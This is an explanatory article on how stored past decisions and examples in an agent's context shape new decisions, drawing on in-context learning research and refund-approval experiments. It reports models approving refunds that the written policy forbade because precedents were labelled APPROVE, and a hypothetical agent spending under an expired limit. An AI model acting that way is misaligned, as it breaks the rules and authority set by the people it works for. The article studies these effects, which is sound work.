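# How past examples and decision records carry over into an AI agent's new decisions

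## What an agent sees and what a record of a past decision contains

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an AI agent when a second program lets it use tools. The model writes a request, such as to search a catalogue or place an order. The second program carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

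Many of an agent's cases resemble earlier ones, and developers often include the earlier decisions in the model's input. An old decision can help the agent decide similar cases consistently, but it can also rest on a price or permission that has since changed or expired.

In an invented example, a company's purchasing agent bought 40 laptops from supplier S on 3 March at £900 each, for a total of £36,000. The finance manager had given the agent a £50,000 spending limit for the first quarter, and S was the only supplier that could deliver before a trial began. On 8 September, someone asks the agent to buy 40 more. S now charges £980 each, the spending limit has expired, and another supplier can deliver sooner.

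### How a March purchase reaches a September decision

A model's context is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context usually includes a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), descriptions of the tools, perhaps some worked examples, the messages and tool results so far, and anything the surrounding program has fetched from elsewhere. Its size is limited by the context window, which OpenAI defines as the maximum number of tokens that a single request can use, including output.

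The model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns a context into an output. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in agents, points out that these numbers stop changing once training ends, so the purchase on 3 March did not alter them. The September agent can use that purchase only if someone or something has put text about it into the context.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation again with every request. OpenAI likewise describes each text request as independent of the others. Both companies offer to store the conversation on their own servers (Anthropic's version is in beta, and its conversations expire five minutes after the last request). The developer then has less to send, but the earlier text is still part of the input, and OpenAI bills for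 it as input.

Researchers have also tried training memories into the weights instead. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports a system that did well on recent material but lost facts as they aged and could not detect when a fact had never entered its memory. Its designers ended up checking its answers against a text store. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains that most deployed agents keep their memory outside the weights because developers cannot easily find, delete, or update a given fact inside them.

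In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of a coding agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no assigned task. Each agent's context reset every hour, and only the files in its workspace carried over. Afterwards the agents generally beat inexperienced ones at set goals such as building a tall tower. When the researchers deleted the entries describing one technique from an agent's files, the agent got worse at the task that needed it. Deleting a false belief that an agent had written down improved its performance.

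### Three ways in

Past decisions can enter an agent's context as few-shot examples, worked cases that show the model how to do a task. A designer picks or writes them in advance, usually because they are typical, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Anthropic recommends a small set of varied, standard cases over a long list of exceptions.

It can also enter as the agent's action history. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, define this exactly for an agent that handles a queue of requests. At step $t$ the history is

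$$h_{<t} = \{x_{1:t-1},\, a_{1:t-1}\},$$

that is, every earlier request $x$ and every action $a$ that the agent took on it. The agent then chooses its next action given that history and the new request. Nobody selects the history for quality. It grows by itself for as long as the session runs.

The last way a record can reach an agent is through a memory store, which keeps records outside the model and returns some of them in later tasks. The surrounding program may insert them automatically, or the agent may search for them with a tool. A returned record can be an account of a single case, a full trajectory (every action and observation from one task), or an abstraction (a rule or summary that a person or program drew from many trajectories). *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, describes a line of work in which an agent with frozen weights improves by storing and rereading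 its own trajectories.

The record of one purchase can reach the agent in all three ways. During the session of 3 March, the laptop order is in the action history. When the session ends, a program may write it to the store, and a search for "laptops" in September may bring it back. A designer who likes how the agent handled the order may also paste it into the system prompt as an example to follow. These categories can overlap, because Anthropic's interface lets a developer write earlier turns in the model's name, and the agent will continue from that fictional history. All of this text reaches the model through the same channel.

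### The five components of a decision record

A decision record is a stored account of one past decision. It becomes a precedent when a person or a system places it in the context for a new, similar case. A complete record of the laptop purchase would have five components, some of which go out of date sooner than others.

| Component | 3 March | 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Case facts: the particulars of the case | 40 laptops, needed before a trial began | 40 more laptops, no deadline mentioned |
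| Reasoning: why the agent chose as it did | Only S could deliver in time | Another supplier is faster |
| Recorded outcome: what the agent decided | BUY from S | Undecided |
| Authority: the standing to act, with its scope and term | The finance manager's £50,000 limit, first quarter only | Lapsed |
| External state: changeable facts about the world | S charges £900 (£36,000 in all); S is the fastest supplier | S charges £980 (£39,200 in all); S is no longer the fastest |

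The case facts and the recorded outcome stay true. The agent bought 40 laptops from S in March, and that is still true in September. The external state and the authority can go stale, which means they were true or valid when recorded but no longer are when used. The statement "S charged £900 on 3 March" also stays true, but an agent makes a mistake if it reads £900 as the current price.

Authority is easy to confuse with external state, since both expire. The agent can look up a current price, but a limit exists only because someone entitled to grant it did so, and looking it up won't renew it. In the example, an agent that compares only the two amounts would find nothing wrong with the September order, which would cost £39,200 against a limit of £50,000, even though the permission for that limit ended on 31 March.

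The reasoning also needs to be split, because "Only S could deliver in time" combines a consideration (whether a supplier can meet the deadline) with its values in March (yes for S, no for the others). The reasoning structure consists of the considerations, their order and the checks, without the values. For the laptops, it might be to find out when the buyer needs the goods, ask which suppliers can meet that date, compare their prices, and confirm that a current limit covers the total. These steps all still apply in September, which is the appeal of a proposal to pass on the reasoning alone.

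*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) sorts agent memory by function and separates factual memory from experiential memory, which builds up an agent's abilities. A decision record contains both kinds. A record of a laptop purchase, for example, holds a lesson about how to buy laptops and a claim about what they cost, often in the same sentence.

### Measuring the influence of a record

To find out whether a record matters, one changes the record, leaves the request alone, and watches the agent's behaviour. The influence of record $r$ on action $a$, given request $x$, is

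$$P(a \mid x, r) - P(a \mid x, r'),$$

where $r'$ is a changed version of the record, or no record at all. A model's output can vary from run to run, so in practice each probability is a share of repeated runs. Suppose the agent orders from S in 70 of 100 runs with the March record in its context, and in 20 of 100 runs without it. The influence of the record on that action is then 0.5, or 50 percentage points. (These figures are invented like the rest of the purchase.)

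Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a request to refund a computer game, along with three similar past cases. The customer had bought the game nine days earlier, had played it for three hours, an hour over the limit for an automatic refund, and complained that an update had removed an advertised feature. When all three past cases were marked DENY, the model approved the refund in none of six runs. When the researchers changed only those three decisions to APPROVE, it approved the refund in all six runs.

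That is an influence of 100 points. But with no past cases, the model approved in one of six runs, so the same APPROVE records have an influence of about 83 points when compared with having no records. A figure for influence therefore means little unless the reader knows what $r'$ was. Removing a record can also remove the search that fetched it, so the comparison can reflect more than the record's content. Yao and colleagues addressed this in another experiment by including a condition in which the search ran but returned nothing. Six runs on one request, which they chose because the model's decisions on it varied, are far too few to establish the usual size of the effect.

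Tian and colleagues use the same kind of difference to measure the effect of the action history. Their agent handles a queue of files, some of them under a legal hold that forbids deletion. They replace one earlier file, which had been released from its hold, with an ordinary file and leave the other requests unchanged. They then compare how often the agent wrongly deletes a file still under hold in the two versions. The difference would be zero for an agent that judged each file by its own status.

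The influence should be zero there because one file's hold has no bearing on another's. In other cases, the right amount depends on the action. The March record's influence is welcome if it makes the agent more likely to ask suppliers for delivery dates, but harmful if it makes the agent more likely to spend under a lapsed limit. One record can do both in the same run, so its influence has to be measured separately for each action.

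The definition also distinguishes keeping a record from acting on it, either of which could be meant by "the agent remembers". A record can remain in the store, and even in the context, without affecting what the agent does. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, with three memory systems in four configurations. Most of the entries that reached the agents were irrelevant to the task. The agents did not use between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the system. Their success rates were within 0.4 percentage points of those of agents with no memory.

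Those percentages come from another language model, which read the log of each run and judged whether the agent had acted on an entry. Nobody reran the task with the entry changed, so the percentages don't measure influence in the sense just defined. An entry could have shifted the odds of a decision without any sign of it in the log. Coding may also be an unusually poor test of memory's value, because in two of the three systems most deliveries repeated something the agent could still see. Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat the number of records in a store as a measure of experience.

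A record can also keep affecting an agent's decisions after its text has left the context. When a conversation nears the context limit, some systems replace it with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. If the agent has written "order from S" in its plan, the summary may keep the plan but drop the March record that led to it. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) divides this persistence in behaviour into stages: whether a memory changes an action, whether the change survives what the agent observes later, and whether the agent recovers if the change was harmful. A purchasing agent that starts an order with S, notices the £980 quote and goes back to compare suppliers has acted on the record and then recovered.

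### Why systems keep decision records

Developers keep these records for three main reasons: to decide similar cases similarly, to let auditors check why an agent did something, and to spare people from answering questions they have already settled. An audit needs only an accurate record stored somewhere. The other two purposes usually require the record to be in the agent's context, where it can also influence decisions in cases it doesn't fit.

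Agno's *Decision Log* describes a log that does this directly, by inserting an agent's recent decisions into the system prompt. Agno is a software framework for building agents. The agent chooses which decisions are significant enough to record, so the log omits the rest. Each record has fields for the decision, the reasoning, the situation, the alternatives, a confidence score, the date and the outcome. ("Outcome" here means what happened afterwards. The recorded outcome in the sense used above, such as BUY or DENY, goes in the "decision" field.) The record has no field for authority, for an expiry date, or for prices and other external state. An agent could write these into the free text, but nothing prompts it to. The sample block in the documentation also omits the date. In that format, the September agent would read that it had bought 40 laptops from S because only S could deliver in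 time, and perhaps that they arrived as planned.

GitLab's *Decision log* (2026), a design for a software-development platform that GitLab still marks as unsettled, describes a simpler record. Each entry has a description, a status (pending or decided), an author, a date and sometimes a person assigned to it. The system reads the log whenever a chat session starts on the relevant piece of work. The author's name helps somewhat in tracing authority, but it doesn't establish whether the author was entitled to decide, or for how long.

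Software vendors and investors make larger claims for such records, which they call "decision traces". In *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*, a post from the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, ashugarg argues that companies store results but lose the reasons for them. In the post's example, an agent proposes a 20% discount although policy caps discounts at 10%. The agent cites three serious outages and a similar exception that a vice-president approved the previous quarter, and the finance department agrees. The sales database records only "20% discount". A full trace would contain the inputs, the policy, the exception, the approver and the change made. Ashugarg expects such traces to become searchable precedent and eventually to let agents handle more of these cases alone.

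In *What are decision traces in a context graph?*, written for the database company Neo4j, Stegeman promises more consistent decisions, easier audits and agents that learn over time, and supplies code that fetches up to three similar past traces before a new decision. Neither piece measures these benefits, and both come from firms that stand to profit from the idea. The complaint about lost reasons is plausible, but the claim that agents decide better when they can see the traces is separate and empirical. Stegeman's sample trace also stores the result of a policy lookup, a refund window of 30 days. If the shop later shortens the window, the trace will still supply the old number for every similar refund.

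*We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*, a reply from the research firm Forrester, objects that much of this is old. Software architects, for example, already write down why they made their major choices. In Forrester's experience, keeping such records accurate was harder than storing them. People also make many of the most consequential decisions in phone calls and corridors, where, Forrester notes, no system records them. For each trace, the firm wants to know who made the decision, under what authority, and whether the trace is still valid. It warns that agents will learn from stale precedents unless someone maintains that information.

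## How examples in the context change a model's next output

Examples in a model's context change how it does a task, but only while they remain there. Researchers call this in-context learning. Forrester must mean this kind of learning, rather than training, when it warns that agents will learn from stale precedents, because a model's weights stay fixed while the agent works.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) brought wide attention to this effect in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They gave it an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). It answered 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly in these three settings, respectively. An answered trivia question rarely contains the answer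 to the next one, so the examples must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing what an answer should look like. The paper left open whether a model learns a new task from examples or recognises one from its training.

Newer models often need examples less. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) gave Llama models of several sizes three examples each and found an average improvement only in the smallest, which has a billion weights. But an example that doesn't improve a model's average score can still change individual decisions.

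### Copying what came next

A model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Most current models are transformers, which do part of this calculation in attention heads. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens in the context to the current one.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can together copy a pattern. Suppose each word is one token, the record of the March purchase contains "order from S", and in September the agent has just written "order from". The first head adds information to each token about the token before it, so the "S" in the March record is marked as following "from". The second head, called an induction head, attends to an earlier token that followed the word the agent has just written. Here that token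 is "S", so the head raises the probability that the model writes "S" next.

This procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It also doesn't depend on whether S is still a good supplier. Olsson and colleagues found that some of the same heads also complete a pattern when the current text is only similar to the earlier text. This looser matching is probably more important for decision records, because a September request seldom repeats the March wording exactly.

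Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In small models built only from attention layers, removing these heads greatly reduced in-context learning. In large models, they had only correlational evidence, mainly that the heads form early in training, when the model suddenly gets better at using its context. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports causal evidence in small models and a more complex mechanism in larger ones.

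In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights and measured how well the models answered when given ten examples. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which compute a compact encoding of the task the examples share. If researchers add this encoding to a model's calculations, the model can do the task without the examples. Disabling function vector heads made the answers substantially worse. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads.

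Part of this disagreement comes from differences in measurement. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, whereas Yin and Steinhardt counted correct answers. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training. A model therefore probably has one mechanism for repeating earlier text and a separate but related one for identifying the task.

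### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from how models are trained. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what the document is about. A list of worked examples is also a document, so the model infers what the examples share. If $D$ is the set of examples, $x$ the new request, $y$ the answer and $t$ a possible task, then

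$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D).$$

The model considers the answer that each task would give and weights it by how probable that task is in light of the examples. For examples with inputs $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

$$p(t \mid D) \propto p(t) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, t).$$

An example therefore counts as evidence only if the possible tasks differ in how probable they make its answer.

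As an illustration with invented numbers, take an agent that decides refund requests and has two possible readings of its job. With a prior probability of 0.9 the task is "apply the rule", and with 0.1 it is "always approve". The rule approves half of all borderline requests. Before the agent sees any records, its chance of approving a borderline request is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. Now put three past cases in its context, all borderline and all approved. The first reading makes three approvals in a row fairly unlikely ($0.5^3 = 0.125$), and the second makes them certain, so

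$$p(\text{always approve} \mid D) = \frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.125} \approx 0.47.$$

The chance of approving the next borderline request rises to $0.47 + 0.53 \times 0.5 \approx 0.74$.

If the rule clearly approved all three past cases, the approvals would be certain under both readings. The probabilities would therefore stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and the chance of approving the next borderline request would stay at 0.55. A single denial in the records would rule out "always approve".

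In the borderline version, a fourth approval would make "always approve" the likelier reading. Real models may need more. Both *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) and *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) model evidence as growing more slowly than the number of examples. The latter puts the tipping point at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

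where $b$ is the prior log-odds of the reading, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ is the discount for repetition. The refund example has $b = \ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$ and $\gamma = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With no discount, $N^*$ is about 3.2 approvals. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is about 10.

Models have followed this arithmetic more closely in some tests than in others. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and most of their errors came from poor starting assumptions about the coin. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state probabilities as evidence arrived, for example about which invented class a protein belonged to. The models generally violated Bayes' rule, but they did far better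 when they could reason at length before answering or run code. A model that can calculate a probability when asked may not do anything similar when it reads three old refund decisions.

The order of the examples is harder to reconcile with the simple formula, in which order makes no difference. Liu (2026, *In-Context Fixation*) tested six open models of up to 8 billion weights. The prompts contained eight examples with the same label, such as "cat", followed by an item that needed a different one, such as "dog". The models chose correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% after a balanced set. One correctly labelled "dog" example among the eight restored accuracy to 100% when it came last and had no effect when it came first. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models also weighted evidence by its position. Sensitivity to order doesn't refute the idea that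 models infer a task, however, because Xie and colleagues also saw it in the models they trained on artificial data to demonstrate their account.

Liu's second objection to the Bayesian account is based on one of the models, where the correct answer could be read from the middle layers before the upper layers replaced it with the repeated label. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the right answer and then discard it. This objection to the formula seems too strong to me, because the formula describes a model's final output, not its intermediate steps.

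### What an example can transmit

Suppose a developer shows the purchasing agent the March laptop order as a worked example. The agent could reuse the order's format, the set of suppliers it may choose from, or the rule for choosing one, which was to use whoever can meet the deadline. It could also reuse the literal values, including the £900 price. The developer probably wants the agent to reuse the format and the rule, and would count a copied price as an error.

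Models readily pick up the format of examples. When Liu labelled film reviews "very positive" or "very negative" instead of "positive" or "negative", the probability that a model began its answer with "very" rose from under 0.1% to between 74% and 98%. The word after "very" depended on which label the examples favoured.

Examples also narrow the set of answers a model is likely to give. When Liu offered four animals as possible answers but labeled none of the examples "dog", the probability of a correct "dog" fell to between about a tenth and two-thirds of its level with balanced examples. When Liu used nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex" as labels, the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. But in the four-animal test, they gave the correct animal no more than about 0.2% without any examples, so the nonsense labels may not have lowered the probability much. If the narrowing carries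 over to agents, a store of records that all end in APPROVE or DENY could make an agent less likely to refer a case to a manager. Liu's main tests used models without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In one tuned model, using the normal chat format reduced the effect of identical labels to 18 points.

The evidence on whether models learn rules from examples has changed over the years. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in 16 examples with random ones. Across six models, each used in two ways, performance dropped by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups they tested, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly.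 The models seemed to take the topic, the format and the possible answers from the examples, and to rely on their training for the rule linking texts to labels.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. Measured against the correct labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. Small models hardly changed their answers. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions fell no lower than random guessing.

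The two results are compatible if examples serve as evidence for one rule or another. On a two-way task, random labels match the ordinary rule about as often as its reverse, so they support neither, and the model follows the rule it learned in training. Reversed labels all support the reverse rule. On this reading, small models follow their training in both experiments because a few examples aren't enough to outweigh it.

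Both studies are old and used models that few developers would now choose for an agent. More recent tests of small open models had mixed results. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight models of 1 to 12 billion weights up to eight examples with reversed labels. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of film reviews fell from over 90% to 47% and 48%, about the level of guessing. This suggests that eight examples were enough to disrupt the old rule but too few to establish the new one. Krishna Kumar draws the stronger conclusion that such models cannot learn a reversed rule, and reports a success rate of exactly zero. But that measure counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which always differ, so no model could have scored above zero.

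*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored models against the reversed labels and found that all of them improved as they saw more examples, with transformers improving the most. The closest evidence for current commercial models is the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, where changing the recorded decisions shifted the approval rates of all three models tested. Those refund requests were close calls, so the models could follow the records without breaking a clear rule.

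Literal values are the least studied of the four. An induction head could plausibly copy a price, a date or an account number from an example into a tool call, since this requires only similar text before the value. It seems to be an open question whether current frontier models do this with developer-written examples.

The closest measurement is in Gumaan (2026), *Feedback That Backfires*, which tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, far smaller than those behind most commercial agents. Gumaan placed a failed tool call and its error message in the context, then compared the probability of that exact call with the probabilities of three alternatives. The failed call's share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to find the cause, and found that the presence of the call's text alone accounted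 for 83% of the effect. The call was the agent's own earlier action, not a developer's example, but the result shows that a small model can become more likely to copy a string even when the context marks it as wrong.

### When records should influence an agent most

The formula for inferring a task also gives the influence of a set of records $D$ on an action $a$, compared with another set $D'$ or with none:

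$$\sum_t p(a \mid x, t)\,\bigl[p(t \mid D) - p(t \mid D')\bigr].$$

If every plausible task leads to the same action on this request, the sum is zero, however much the records have changed the weights. Records can change the decision a lot when the request is ambiguous, meaning that the tasks lead to different actions. Similar past cases should change it most, because they are evidence about the point on which the tasks differ.

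If an agent copies from matching records, those records should also affect close decisions more than near-certain ones. Suppose a matching record raises the log-odds of writing APPROVE by 1. An agent with a 50% chance of approving would then have a 73% chance, while one with a 1% chance would have about a 2.7% chance. A closer match in wording should raise the log-odds more.

The prediction that records have little influence where a rule settles the case depends on whether every possible reading of the records applies the rule. In the refund illustration, the three borderline approvals would raise the chance of approving a request that the rule plainly forbids from 0.10 to 0.47. This increase is larger than the one for a borderline request, because "always approve" ignores the rule. If the second reading were "apply the rule, and approve close calls", the figures for borderline requests would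 be the same, but the chance of approving a forbidden request would stay at zero.

Yao and colleagues' results look more like this second version. Changing the recorded decisions shifted approval of a borderline request by about 42 points when the records were near-copies of that request, and by about 9 when they came from another request. Approval of clearer requests shifted only slightly, but these were tested only with records from other requests, so near-copies might have more effect. Stating the rule in the system prompt may not be enough to prevent the records from influencing decisions. When Gupta and colleagues told models how a coin was biased and also showed them flips, the flips had more influence than the statement.

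The accounts lead to different predictions when every past record is an approval that the rule clearly required. Such approvals are not evidence for a policy of always approving, so an agent that only inferred its task would ignore them when deciding a borderline request. An agent that copied would still become more likely to write APPROVE, because that word followed "Decision:" in every record.

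A rule can settle a request only if the facts it depends on are in the context. If the March record gives the spending limit but not its end date, nothing in the context rules out the September order, and the nearly identical March purchase ended in BUY.

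## What retrieved past decisions do to a new decision

The record of the March laptop purchase could influence the September decision through its case facts or its outcome. An experiment that only adds or removes the whole record can't show which one did. Yao and colleagues changed the two separately, using refund and claim requests that a model had to decide under a written policy.

### Changing outcomes and facts separately

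The researchers paraphrased nine public policies as five or six numbered rules each. The policies included Steam's refund terms, Airbnb's rebooking policy and the US tax authority's rules on penalty relief. One person wrote 310 requests meant to be hard to decide. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then decided each request four times without past cases. It approved 65 of them at least once but not every time. These requests, which the paper calls borderline, became the test set.

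For each borderline request, the same person wrote six near-copies, changing one to five details in each. In the writer's judgement, three deserved approval under the policy and three deserved denial. Yao and colleagues call the facts of the first three approve-side and those of the other three deny-side. In the experiment, a lookup tool returned the three near-copies from one side as similar past cases. All three ended with "Decision: APPROVE", all three ended with "Decision: DENY", or none had a decision line. The paper calls the recorded decision the label. The system prompt always told the model to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts of the request.

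In the Steam request described earlier, the customer had played for three hours, which is over the two-hour limit, and the policy leaves such requests to discretionary review. The three deny-side near-copies all kept the complaint about the removed co-op mode. In one, the customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. In another, the customer had a cheating ban on the game, which also rules out a refund. In the third, the customer had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours.

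These cases led to approval in all six runs when labeled APPROVE and in none when labeled DENY. Without labels, they led to approval in none of six runs. At least two of the APPROVE labels broke the policy outright, yet the model followed them. In one run it explained that the removed feature was a valid ground for a refund, "as in similar past cases".

The approve-side cases differed from the request only in playing time, which ranged from 40 to 90 minutes. When the cases were given without labels, the model also never approved the request. But it had approved the request in only one of six runs without any past cases, so the approval rate could hardly drop. An effect of the cases' facts can only be detected by averaging over many requests.

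### The label effect and the facts contrast

Each percentage below is DeepSeek's approval rate over 390 decisions (65 requests, six runs each). Without past cases, the rate was 55.1%.

| Facts of the three past cases | All labeled DENY | No labels | All labeled APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve-side | 5.6% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Deny-side | 28.7% | 59.2% | 73.6% |

The label effect $L$ is the rise in approval when the labels change from DENY to APPROVE and the facts stay the same, averaged over the two sets of facts:

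$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(44.1 - 5.6) + (73.6 - 28.7)\bigr] = 41.7 \text{ points}.$$

The facts contrast $F$ compares the two sets of facts when neither has labels:

$$F = 33.1 - 59.2 \approx -26.2 \text{ points},$$

where the last digit reflects the unrounded rates. The model was therefore less likely to approve a request after reading about three similar customers who deserved approval. The 95% intervals run from 31.3 to 52.0 points for the label effect and from −40.0 to −12.8 for the facts contrast. The label effect was positive and the facts contrast negative under all nine policies.

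Part of this pattern resembles ordinary legal reasoning. If a shop has refunded customers with weaker claims than yours, you have a good argument for a refund. Similarly, the approval rate is highest (73.6%) when the past cases are weaker and labeled APPROVE, and lowest (5.6%) when they are stronger and labeled DENY. But that argument depends on knowing how the past cases ended, and the difference in approval rates between weaker and stronger past cases is about as large without labels (26 points) as with APPROVE labels (29.5) or DENY labels (23.1). So the facts of past cases seem to affect the new decision separately from their outcomes.

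The effects of the labels and the case facts partly cancel when the records are correct. Correctly labeled approvals lowered the approval rate from 55.1% to 44.1%, and correctly labeled denials lowered it to 28.7%. The approval labels had a large effect, but the facts of the approved cases more than offset it. A developer who tested only whole records would see that adding three correct approvals made the model stricter, and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores recorded outcomes.

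GPT-5.6 Luna gave similar results on the same 65 requests, with a label effect of 32.7 points and a facts contrast of −21.0. Yao and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 only on 34 borderline requests under the policies of six invented organisations, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. The label effect on these requests was 30.9 points for Haiku, 31.2 for Luna and 53.7 for DeepSeek. Yao and colleagues gave Haiku only labeled cases, so its facts contrast is unknown.

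In further runs on the invented policies, the label effect in DeepSeek stayed between 41 and 46 points whether the past cases appeared in a user's message, one of the model's own earlier messages or a tool result. Letting the model reason before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points. But reasoning also lowered the approval rate when the model saw no past cases, from 54.4% to 25.0%, which may explain part of the reduction.

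### Why approvable cases might lower approval

Most of the facts contrast comes from the approve-side cases. When unlabeled, these cases lowered approval by 22.3 points compared with a search that returned nothing. The deny-side cases raised it by 6.7 points, with an interval that included zero.

Yao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that the model uses the past cases to work out what the new request lacks. If three past customers each played for under two hours, a new customer who played for three hours stands out as over the limit. This is a reasonable way to use precedent, but it can mislead if the model counts the missing feature against the customer even where the rules don't make it decisive. The second is a contrast bias, in which strong cases raise the standard for later cases, much as a decent essay can look worse after three excellent ones.

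The approve-side facts clearly lower approval even on requests that people would approve, so they do more than correct a model that approves too much. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone. They agreed on approval for 19, denial for 20, and "insufficient information" for one. If the facts only corrected mistakes, they should lower approval mainly on the requests people would deny, but the facts contrast was −23.3 points on those requests and −24.6 on the ones people would approve. The interval for the difference is wide, from about −25 to 24 points.

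This result doesn't decide between the two readings, because both predict it. A request that deserves approval can still lack something its approvable near-copies have, and a raised standard would count against it too. Separating the readings would require approvable past cases that qualify under a rule unrelated to anything the request lacks. These cases should have no effect if the model checks for what is missing, but should still lower approval if strong cases raise the standard. Nobody has run this test. The past cases borrowed from other requests, described next, come closest, but for 52 of the 65 requests they relied entirely on rules that the request's own approvable near-copies also used.

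### How similar the past case has to be

In another run, Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek near-copies of a different borderline request under the same policy, instead of near-copies of the request it was deciding. The label effect fell to 9.0 points, from 42.7 with the request's own near-copies in the same run. The facts contrast changed much less, from −29.0 to −22.3. The researchers had set a criterion for each effect in advance, which required, among other things, that its interval exclude zero. The label effect failed because its interval started at exactly 0.0.

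The label effect doesn't always shrink this much. On the invented policies, clear cases that were not copies of the request still produced a label effect of 15 to 23 points. How much the effect matters in practice probably depends on how repetitive the work is. A shop that handles thousands of complaints about the same game will have stored near-copies of most new requests.

On cases that weren't borderline for DeepSeek, no label effect met its criterion. On 72 such cases, the effect was 4.0 points (p = 0.0504, where the criterion required p < 0.05). But these cases were tested only with precedents from another request, and in the same run such precedents moved even the borderline requests by only 11.5 points.

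Luna's results suggest that near-copies could influence settled cases too. The researchers chose the requests because they were close calls for DeepSeek, but without past cases Luna decided 45 of the 65 the same way in all six runs. Its label effect was 27.2 points on those 45, compared with 45.0 on the other 20. Six identical decisions don't prove that a model is certain, but anyone who checked by running it a few times would think the case was settled.

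Yao and colleagues also wrote 24 cases that a single calculation settles, such as whether a customer returned an item within 14 days. DeepSeek answered 79.9% correctly with no past cases, 93.8% with three correctly labeled ones, and 81.2% with three wrongly labeled ones. The difference between correct and wrong labels did not meet the criterion set for it. If the difference is real, correct precedents helped the model apply the rule, while wrong ones did little harm compared with having none.

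### Anchoring on earlier judgements

The label effect resembles anchoring, in which people's estimates move toward a value they have just seen, even an uninformative one. A label on a near-copy of the request is almost an earlier verdict on the request itself, which may explain why it has much more influence than a label on a different case.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how an earlier score affects a model's new score for the same text. They asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a prior score, which was a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores in this condition. The share of passes fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 for GPT-4.1, though calling the text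 a revision may have caused some of the drop.

In a second test, on a company's classification data, a wrong earlier label reversed about 10% of judgements that had been correct. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier score reduced the overall shift in scores. A developer who lets an agent reconsider a request should therefore probably leave the first verdict out of the context.

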